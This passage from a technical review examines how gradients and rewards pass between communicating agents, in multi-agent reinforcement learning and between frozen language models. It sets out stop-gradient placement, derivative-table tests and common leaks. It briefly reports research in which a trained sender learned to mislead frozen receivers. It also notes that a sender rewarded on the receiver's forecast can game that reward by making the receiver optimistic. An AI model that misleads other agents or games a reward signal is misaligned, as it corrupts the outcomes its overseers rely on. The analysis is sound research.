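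*J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) passes messages from one frozen model to another. One part of the message mixes the receiver's own token embeddings in proportions that the sender computed. The other part describes one of the sender's intermediate states by how strongly it points towards each of 32 tokens. The token directions come from an averaged Jacobian, a table of derivatives of a model's later layers with respect to an earlier one. J-Comm takes derivatives only within each model, to compute these directions, and never uses them to change weights. With an 8-billion-parameter sender and a 4-billion-parameter receiver, it scored 54.55% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 45.96% when the sender wrote its plan as text.

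Other systems train a small connector between models. Cache-to-Cache trains a component that merges the sender's cache into the receiver's, and Mixture of Thoughts trains a router and layers that let one model attend to the others' hidden states. According to Liu, such systems keep the language models frozen. A loss on the receiver's answer can then change how the connector translates a message, but not how the sender computes it.

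The labels in Liu's survey need checking against the original papers. The survey lists ThoughtComm as training-free but describes it as having a learnable gate. It also calls Interlat training-free when both agents run the same model, but experiments in the Interlat paper contradict this.

### Interlat: which weights the receiver's loss reaches

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Interlat in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*. The sender writes a plan for a task, and Interlat passes on the sender's last-layer hidden state for every token of the plan. An adapter, made of a small attention layer and a projection, converts these states. The receiver reads the converted states as part of its input and then has to carry out the task.

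The two agents were trained in separate stages. In the first stage, the sender was a fixed, off-the-shelf model that received no gradient, and training changed only the receiver and the adapter. The main loss was cross-entropy, which is higher the less probability the receiver assigned to the correct response. A second term rewarded the receiver for giving different outputs when it got a message from the wrong task, and a third kept its outputs close to those it would give after reading the plan as text.

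In the second stage, they froze the receiver and the adapter and trained a new sender to produce much shorter messages. All three losses pass through the frozen receiver or its adapter back into the sender's weights:

- the cross-entropy of the receiver's output when it reads the short message
- the difference between the receiver's outputs with the short and the full message, weighted towards the places where the full message made the receiver more certain
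- the angle between the average internal features that the two messages produce on the receiver's side

Interlat trains a new sender with losses on a frozen receiver's output. The sender's only training signal is the cross-agent gradient from those losses, which pushes it towards messages that help the receiver. Because the receiver is frozen, the sender has to adapt to a code the receiver already understands. When Blumenkamp and Prorok instead trained a sender against frozen receivers on the sender's own return, it learned to mislead them.

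Du and colleagues tested the agents on ALFWorld, a benchmark of text-based household tasks. The tasks are set in rooms that appeared in the training tasks ("seen") or did not ("unseen"). The table gives the percentage of successful runs with 7-billion-parameter models.

| Message | Did the receiver's loss train the sender? | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| Plan as text | No | 64.3 | 62.4 |
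| Full hidden states | No | 70.5 | 65.4 |
| First 128 hidden states, untrained sender | No | 64.6 | 60.3 |
| 128 hidden states, trained sender | Yes | 68.1 | 62.9 |
| First 8 hidden states, untrained sender | No | 64.0 | 57.5 |
| 8 hidden states, trained sender | Yes | 66.4 | 60.5 |

The best result therefore came without any gradient into the sender. The gradient helped with short messages, adding 2 to 4 points. This comparison is only approximate, because results varied by about 2 points between runs and the untrained sender was an instruction-tuned model, while the trained one started from a base model. When Du and colleagues removed the cross-entropy loss, success fell by 2.4 points on seen tasks and rose slightly on unseen ones. Removing either of the other two losses hurt more, which suggests that the sender learned mainly to reproduce the effect of the full message.

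They claim joint end-to-end training only for systems with three agents. In the chain, a strategist sends a message to a compiler, which refines it and passes it to the actor that carries out the task. In the tree, two agents each send a message directly to the actor. Every sender produces 32 hidden states without writing any text, so no sampled token blocks the gradient. If the actor's loss trains the whole chain, its gradient reaches the compiler through the compiler's message, then the strategist through the strategist's message. But their account of these experiments doesn't specify the loss or which weights it updates, so readers can't confirm from it that the agents were jointly trained.

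| System (0.5-billion-parameter models) | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, text | 57.9 | 50.8 |
| Chain of three, text | 58.3 | 51.9 |
| Tree of three, text | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| Two agents, hidden states | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| Chain of three, hidden states | 62.1 | 59.4 |
| Tree of three, hidden states | 62.9 | 60.8 |

Du and colleagues attribute the gains to the hidden states rather than the number of agents. But going from two agents to a tree of three helped the text agents more (3.3 and 6.0 points) than the agents that passed hidden states (1.7 and 3.3). The change also shortened the messages and altered the training, so the table doesn't measure what joint training contributed.

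### Separate rewards

These systems provide no evidence about agents with separate rewards. LatentMAS and J-Comm involve no training, and Interlat's stated losses all compare the receiver's behaviour with a reference and use no reward. Liu's survey records whether a system needs training but not which agent's outcome is used to train which agent, and it treats messages learned from task rewards as a neighbouring field.

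The derivation for rule (b) doesn't depend on the size of the networks, though. Suppose several copies of one language model pass hidden states to one another, each copy earns its own reward, and the program backpropagates the sum of their losses through the messages. The receiver's return then trains how the sender writes hidden states, as in IC3Net. If the copies exchange sampled text instead, and each copy's return multiplies only the log-probabilities of its own tokens, the sender's return trains how the sender writes text.

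The training pipeline can also determine whether the gradient reaches the sender, even when the architecture stays the same. Interlat passes the same kind of hidden state in both of its two-agent stages, but a fixed model produces the messages in the first stage, so the receiver's loss trains the sender only in the second.

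## Stopping the gradient and checking that it has stopped

When all the agents train together, no frozen sender blocks the gradient of the receiver's loss, so the builder has to deliberately cut the gradient's path through the messages and then check that no other path remains.

### Where to cut

The most direct place to stop the gradient is the received message. A CommNet agent would read the average of sg(h_i) over the other agents instead of the average of h_i, where sg(·) is the stop-gradient operator. It receives the same numbers, and its loss still trains the weights it applies to them. The program has to stop the gradient in every round of communication. If it does so only in the last round, the gradient of the receiver's loss still flows through the receiver's own earlier hidden state into the messages that helped to form it.

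In IC3Net, where the program stops the gradient also determines whether the matrix C, which multiplies the averaged messages, is trained. If the program stops the gradient at each h_i, the receivers' losses still train C. If it stops the gradient at the finished input c_j, no loss trains C, so C keeps its random initial values.

Stopping the gradient at the received message leaves the sender's own loss in place. In CommNet and IC3Net, the message is the hidden state that the sender also acts on, so the sender's return still trains it. The other agents may still learn to read the message, but the sender's return doesn't train the sender to record information that only they need. *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, by Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, reports that many architectures use one internal representation for both acting and communicating. If the sender has a separate message output,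 as in DIAL, no loss trains that output once the gradient is stopped.

When each agent treats incoming messages as constants, the sender also loses the gradient from its own return through the receiver's reply. In the version of the worked game with a reply, that path contributed (−0.075, +0.05) to the gradient of the sender's messages.

Another option is to stop the gradient at the encoder's output. The sender computes its message as M(sg(h_i)), where M is a small network used only for messages. The receivers' losses then train M, so their returns still determine what the messages contain, but the gradients don't reach the layers that the sender uses to act.

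The third option is to sample the message and train it on the sender's own return, which is rule (a). If the message is a number with random noise added, the program has to treat the sampled number as a constant. Many libraries offer two sampling functions, and one of them passes gradients through the sample, which would restore the gradient path between the agents.

Some software stops the gradient by default. The multi-agent interface of RLlib, a reinforcement learning library, lets agents communicate only through actions and observations. RLlib stores a message as part of the receiver's observation, and the losses treat stored observations as fixed data. Blumenkamp and Prorok published a small code example to work around this. Replaying isolated steps from a buffer also stops the gradient, so Lo and colleagues had to store whole episodes to keep DIAL's gradient.

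| Cut | What still trains the message | Does a receiver's loss reach the sender's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| At the received message | The sender's own loss, if the message is also its hidden state; otherwise nothing | No |
| At the encoder's output | The receivers' losses, through the message network | Yes, but only the message network |
| Sampled message with the sender's return | The sender's return | No |

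### The table of cross-agent derivatives

When agents share a network, you can't tell from the gradient the optimiser receives whether the cross-agent gradient has been stopped, because the remaining terms still add up to an ordinary-looking gradient on the same weights. Looking at one agent's loss at a time doesn't help either, because its gradient on the shared weights combines the part that came through the agent's own computations with any that came through the other agents'.

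To run the test, the builder gives each agent its own copy of the weights, with the same values in every copy, and computes a table. The entry in row j and column i is the norm of ∂L_j/∂θ_i, the gradient of agent j's loss with respect to agent i's copy. The diagonal entries measure each agent's effect on its own copy, and the off-diagonal entries measure the cross-agent gradients. Foerster and colleagues call RIAL end-to-end trainable within each agent and DIAL end-to-end trainable across agents. RIAL has nonzero entries only on the diagonal, even when its agents share weights, while DIAL also has them off the diagonal.

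The worked game shows why the copies are needed. Suppose the shared weights are the messages m_0 and m_1 and a number b, initially 0, which the receiver adds to the message before choosing its action. Under rule (b), the gradient of the receiver's return is (−0.15, +0.10) for the sender's messages, with norm √(0.0225 + 0.01) ≈ 0.18, and −0.05 for b in the receiver's copy. The loss gradients have the opposite signs and the same norms.

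| Gradient of the receiver's loss | Sender's copy | Receiver's copy | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| After the cut at the received message | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The gradient on the shared weights is nonzero in both rows. In this game, the sender's share is still identifiable because only the sender uses m_0 and m_1. In a real network, the same layers process observations for both acting and communicating, so the difference is visible only in the separate copies.

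The full test has these steps:

1. Record a batch of episodes in which messages actually arrive. Open all gates, and make sure the episodes are longer than the delay between sending and reading.
2. Give each agent its own copy of the weights. Layers that combine several agents' messages, such as attention, belong to the receiver.
3. Compute each agent's complete loss separately, with the critic, entropy and auxiliary terms that training uses.
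4. Differentiate each loss with respect to every copy and fill in the table.
5. Add up all the gradients and compare the result with the one from the training program. If they differ, the test isn't examining the code that will run.
6. Remove the stop-gradient and repeat. The off-diagonal entries should now be nonzero.

Step 6 guards against zeros in the table that don't come from the stop-gradient. A closed gate, a receiver out of range or an episode that ends too early can produce the same zeros. In the recurrent version of CommNet, a message arrives one step after the sender computes it, so a one-step test would pass even without a stop-gradient.

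With the stop-gradient in place, the off-diagonal entries must be exactly zero. Even a very small nonzero value means that the gradient still has a path. The test also has to use automatic differentiation. Changing a weight slightly and measuring the change in the loss, the other usual way to check a derivative, would give a nonzero result even after a correct cut. This is because the stop-gradient doesn't change the values passed forward, so a different message still changes what the receiver does.

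Checking derivatives with respect to the sender's observation is quicker because it needs no copies, but it can miss a gradient. If the program cuts the gradient at the encoder's output, the receiver's loss has zero derivative with respect to the sender's observation but still trains the message network.

### Where gradients leak

An off-diagonal entry that isn't zero usually comes from one of these places:

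- Recurrent state: A receiver's hidden state keeps the effect of old messages. If the program cuts only the current message, the loss can travel back through the hidden state to an earlier one. A cut at every reading step closes this path. Limiting how far errors travel back through time only shortens it.
- Attention: In TarMAC, a sender contributes both a value and a signature. Stopping the gradient at the values leaves the receiver's loss free to train the signatures, which determine how much attention the message gets. The program should stop both, except for the agent's own message to itself.
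- Normalisation across agents: Some layers subtract an average taken over the whole batch, and the batch often contains all the agents. With two agents, x_1 becomes (x_1 − x_2)/2, so agent 1's loss has a derivative of −1/2 with respect to agent 2's activation, even if the agents exchange no messages. Normalising each agent's activations separately avoids this.
- The critic: A central critic such as TarMAC's needs its own stop-gradients on the hidden states it reads, because cutting the messages doesn't block its error.
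- Auxiliary losses: Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, add a loss that encourages receivers to act differently when they get messages. Their messages are discrete symbols, so the loss trains only the receiver. Over a differentiable channel, it would also train the senders to write messages with more influence.

*Achieving individual rewards with agent grouping*, a question on the forum of Ray, the project that includes RLlib, contains code with several of these leaks. The user groups the agents so that they can exchange messages within a time step, but the code averages the encoded observations of all agents across all recorded time steps, and every agent reads that same average. Each agent's loss therefore reaches the other agents' encodings, as well as encodings from unrelated time steps. Each receiver should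 instead get its own average, taken only over the other agents' messages from the same time step.

This mistake also makes the network learn from messages that differ from the ones it acts on, because the list is short when the agents act but contains the whole batch in training. In the same code, the critic takes the averaged messages and the action logits as input, so its error trains the encoders and the policy. A separate network for writing messages runs at every step, but nothing uses its output, so no loss trains it.

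### Returns that enter as multipliers

The derivative table can't detect every way in which one agent's outcomes train another. Each return enters a score-function loss as a fixed number, so the derivatives don't show where that number came from. With the agent grouping in the forum post, for example, RLlib treats the group as one agent and adds the individual rewards together, so every agent's actions are trained on the sum. A perfect stop-gradient at the messages wouldn't change this.

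Normalised advantages can let one agent's outcome affect another's update even without a gradient between them, and this is easy to overlook. Many programs subtract the average advantage of a batch and divide by its standard deviation. Suppose a batch holds two advantages, 1 for the sender and 3 for the receiver. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the sender's advantage becomes −1 and its action becomes less likely. If the receiver's advantage were −3, the average would be −1 and the standard deviation 2, so the sender's advantage would become +1 and its action would become more likely. The effect on a single agent is smaller in a large batch, but it disappears only if the program normalises each agent's advantages separately.

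A further test catches these cases. It changes only the receiver's rewards in the saved batch, keeping the observations, messages and actions fixed, and recomputes the returns, the advantages and the gradient on the sender's copy. If the separation works, the sender's gradient is the same with the original and changed rewards. The test should also compare the final updates, because limiting the total size of the gradient over all agents shrinks the sender's update whenever the receiver's gradient is large.

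Both tests are necessary. Changing the rewards doesn't reveal a leak through an entropy bonus or an auxiliary loss, which may not depend on rewards, and the derivative table doesn't reveal returns that enter as multipliers.

### Why changing the reward and retraining is weaker

A more obvious experiment is to train the system twice, with different rewards for the receiver, and compare the messages. The result is hard to interpret because the messages can change even if no gradient passes through them. With a shared network, the receiver's return still trains the layers that produce every agent's messages. A receiver with a different reward also behaves differently, which changes what the sender observes and may change the sender's own reward.

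The experiment can also miss a gradient. In the worked game, suppose the receiver earns 1 for a ≠ s instead of a = s. Rule (b) then gives the messages (+0.15, −0.10) instead of (−0.15, +0.10). They move apart just as fast, in the opposite direction, so they are as informative as before. Measuring only how much the messages reveal about the state would show no difference, although the receiver's return trained them in both runs.

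Testing whether agents use their messages doesn't show whether the gradient has stopped, because a receiver can learn to rely on messages that its loss never trained. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests message use by training a small classifier to predict an agent's action from the combined messages it received, with the agent's own contribution removed. Higher accuracy indicates that the messages influence the agent more. In a predator-prey game, this influence generally grew as messages could carry more information, and it was strongest for continuous messages, closely followed by strings of bits.

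In an experiment by Eccles and colleagues, one agent could see treasure but never reach it, and another could reach it but had to search for it. The agents trained independently and exchanged discrete symbols, so no gradient crossed between them. After 100 frames of an episode, the researchers replaced the messages with a constant symbol that usually meant one particular tunnel. In a typical run, the second agent reached that tunnel after 36 frames on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone, which shows that its behaviour depended on them.

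### What replaces the receiver's gradient

In the worked game, cutting the gradient at the received message leaves the sender untrained, and the receiver earns 0.6 instead of 1. The drop in reward is smaller with a wide channel, because even an untrained network usually produces different numbers for different observations, and the receiver can learn to tell them apart. With a one-bit channel, a random sender gives two states the same bit about half the time, and the receiver then can't distinguish them from the message.

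Blumenkamp and Prorok's code example shows how much reward can depend on messages. Each agent earns reward only for moving to the next agent's goal, which it can't see. For continuous movement, the average reward was −0.75 with a differentiable channel and −15.3 without communication. For movement on a grid, it was −3.95 and −21.2. They say that agents can solve the task only with a differentiable channel, but they compared it with no channel, not with a channel behind a stop-gradient.

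#### Losses for signalling and listening

Eccles and colleagues kept RIAL's sampled messages and dealt with its slow start by adding two losses. The signalling loss encourages a speaker to send different messages in different situations:

−λ · H(average message distribution) + (H(message | history) − H_target)²

H is the entropy. The loss is low if the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall, but is much less random in any particular situation. They set a target for the entropy in a given situation because simply maximising the information in the messages led to poor solutions. The listening loss is

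−Σ_a | π(a | with messages) − π̄(a | messages set to zero) |

The loss is low if the listener's action probabilities change when it gets messages. The program learns π̄ with a separate loss and holds it constant in this one, so the listener has to change its own policy to lower this loss. Implementations should follow the formulas, because the published pseudocode leaves out several of the minus signs in them.

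Neither loss uses a return, and most ways of lowering them don't help with the task. They only make agents start using the channel, so that training on rewards can then improve how they use it. Eccles and colleagues tested them 50 times per setting on two tasks with a team reward. In the first, the speaker sees a handwritten digit and sends one of 20 symbols, and the listener must give the sum of that digit and its own. The second is the treasure hunt. A run is good if it scores above 0.2 in the first task or above 13 in the second, the best score agents achieved there without a channel.

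| Added loss | Good runs, digit sum | Good runs, treasure hunt | Average reward, treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% | 12.45 |
| Listening | 88% | 64% | 13.94 |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% | 14.22 |
| Both | 100% | 94% | 15.14 |

Even with both losses, agents in the treasure hunt often settled for partial solutions, such as reporting on only one tunnel. Giving the speaker an extra reward for influencing the listener did not help in the digit task and brought no significant gain in the treasure hunt. Eccles and colleagues suggest this is because the most influential message for a given listener is the same whatever the speaker sees, so the reward doesn't teach the speaker to distinguish situations.

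#### Reconstructing the observation

In *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021) train messages only on how well a decoder can reconstruct the sender's observation from them. The decoder reconstructs 128 features that an image encoder extracts from the observation, not the image itself. The agents don't share weights.

The agent also uses the image encoder to choose its actions, so its own policy loss still shapes the features that the message describes. The reconstruction target is an output of the same encoder, so without a stop-gradient on the target, training could lower the reconstruction error by making all features alike.

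The paper compares the method on three tasks. In the image game, two agents each have to name which of ten classes the other sees. In the door game, two agents earn 1 if they open a red door before a blue one. In the third, three agents search a grid for a goal, and fewer steps are better.

| Training of the messages | Image game, reward | Door game, reward | Goal search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
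| No messages | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| Own reward, as in RIAL | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| Own reward with signalling and listening losses | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| Reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Training the message on reward as well as reconstruction made results worse in the image game and the door game and no better in the goal search. Lin, Huh and colleagues point out that their agents describe whatever they observe, without selecting what matters, and that the method assumes the same architecture and loss for every agent. The method also gives a sender no way to withhold information, so the prey in IC3Net could hide its position under this method only if the builder kept IC3Net's gate.

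#### Matching the messages of other agents

*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (Lo, Foerster and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct evidence on what is lost by stopping the gradient. The method assumes that messages sent at about the same time describe the same situation, as seen by different agents. A contrastive loss trains the message output to make each message more like others sent within a few steps in the same episode, and less like messages from other episodes. The reinforcement learning loss trains the rest of the agent. Each agent compares its own messages with those it received, so an implementation has to hold the received messages constant. Otherwise one agent's loss would train another agent's sender.

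They compared the method with reconstruction and with DIAL on a traffic junction, a predator-prey game and a goal search, with six training runs each and no shared weights. Their method did best on all three tasks, and reconstruction was the strongest of the other methods. DIAL did worse than both, although it was the only method that passed gradients between agents. When they restored the cross-agent gradient by adding DIAL's training to each of the other two methods, performance generally got worse, except in the goal search, where it stayed about the same.

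They also compared the messages that two agents produced from the same observations. The average similarity, where 1 means that the messages point in the same direction, was 0.92 to 0.98 with the contrastive method, depending on the task, and 0.50 to 0.69 with DIAL. A small classifier correctly identified which of five areas contained the goal 91% of the time from the contrastive method's messages and 68% of the time from DIAL's.

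These results count against the assumption that cutting the gradient must hurt performance, but the agents here had separate weights, and Foerster and colleagues found that DIAL needed shared weights to find its best protocols. Lo, Foerster and colleagues suspect that DIAL is hard to stabilise without them. With a shared network, agents already write messages in the same way, so the contrastive loss would help less and DIAL might do better.

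All three alternatives come from cooperative tasks. Eccles and colleagues warn that signalling and listening can both hurt an agent whose interests differ from the others', because the others can exploit that agent through the channel. Lo, Foerster and colleagues expect their method to need stronger constraints on the messages when there are adversaries.

#### Paying the sender with the receiver's forecast

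*Generalizing Emergent Communication* (Unger and Bruni, 2020) trains the sender on the receiver's success without passing any gradient between the agents. The receiver moves through a small grid world, knows which object to find, and sees only its own cell and the one in front of it. The sender sees the whole grid but doesn't know which object to find, and it sends sequences of discrete symbols. The environment rewards only the receiver. The sender's reward for a message is the receiver's own estimate of its future return after reading it, slightly discounted. Each message counts as a separate one-step task for the sender.

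The off-diagonal entries of the derivative table are zero in this design, but the receiver's outcomes still train the sender through the sender's reward. Changing the receiver's rewards in a saved batch wouldn't reveal this either, because the receiver's critic has to learn from the new rewards before its estimate changes. A builder who wants each agent to learn only from its own outcomes also has to check where every agent's reward comes from.

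If a sender is trained on the receiver's estimate instead of the actual return, it can score higher by making the receiver optimistic, because the receiver makes the estimate from what it can see. In the worked game with noisy messages, the receiver doesn't know s, so before the messages carry any information, its estimate depends only on the number it reads, and the average gradient lowers both m_0 and m_1. If the receiver's actual return multiplies the message's log-probability instead, the average gradient is (−0.12, +0.08), and the messages move apart as they do under rule (b).

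In Unger and Bruni's experiments, the agents still learned useful codes. When the sender wrote at every step, the receiver reached its goal almost as quickly as a receiver that could see the whole grid. The advantage shrank when the sender wrote only every few steps, and with one message per episode, the agents did little better than without communication. Unger and Bruni think this is partly because the receiver has trouble estimating its return over long intervals, which makes the sender's reward less reliable.
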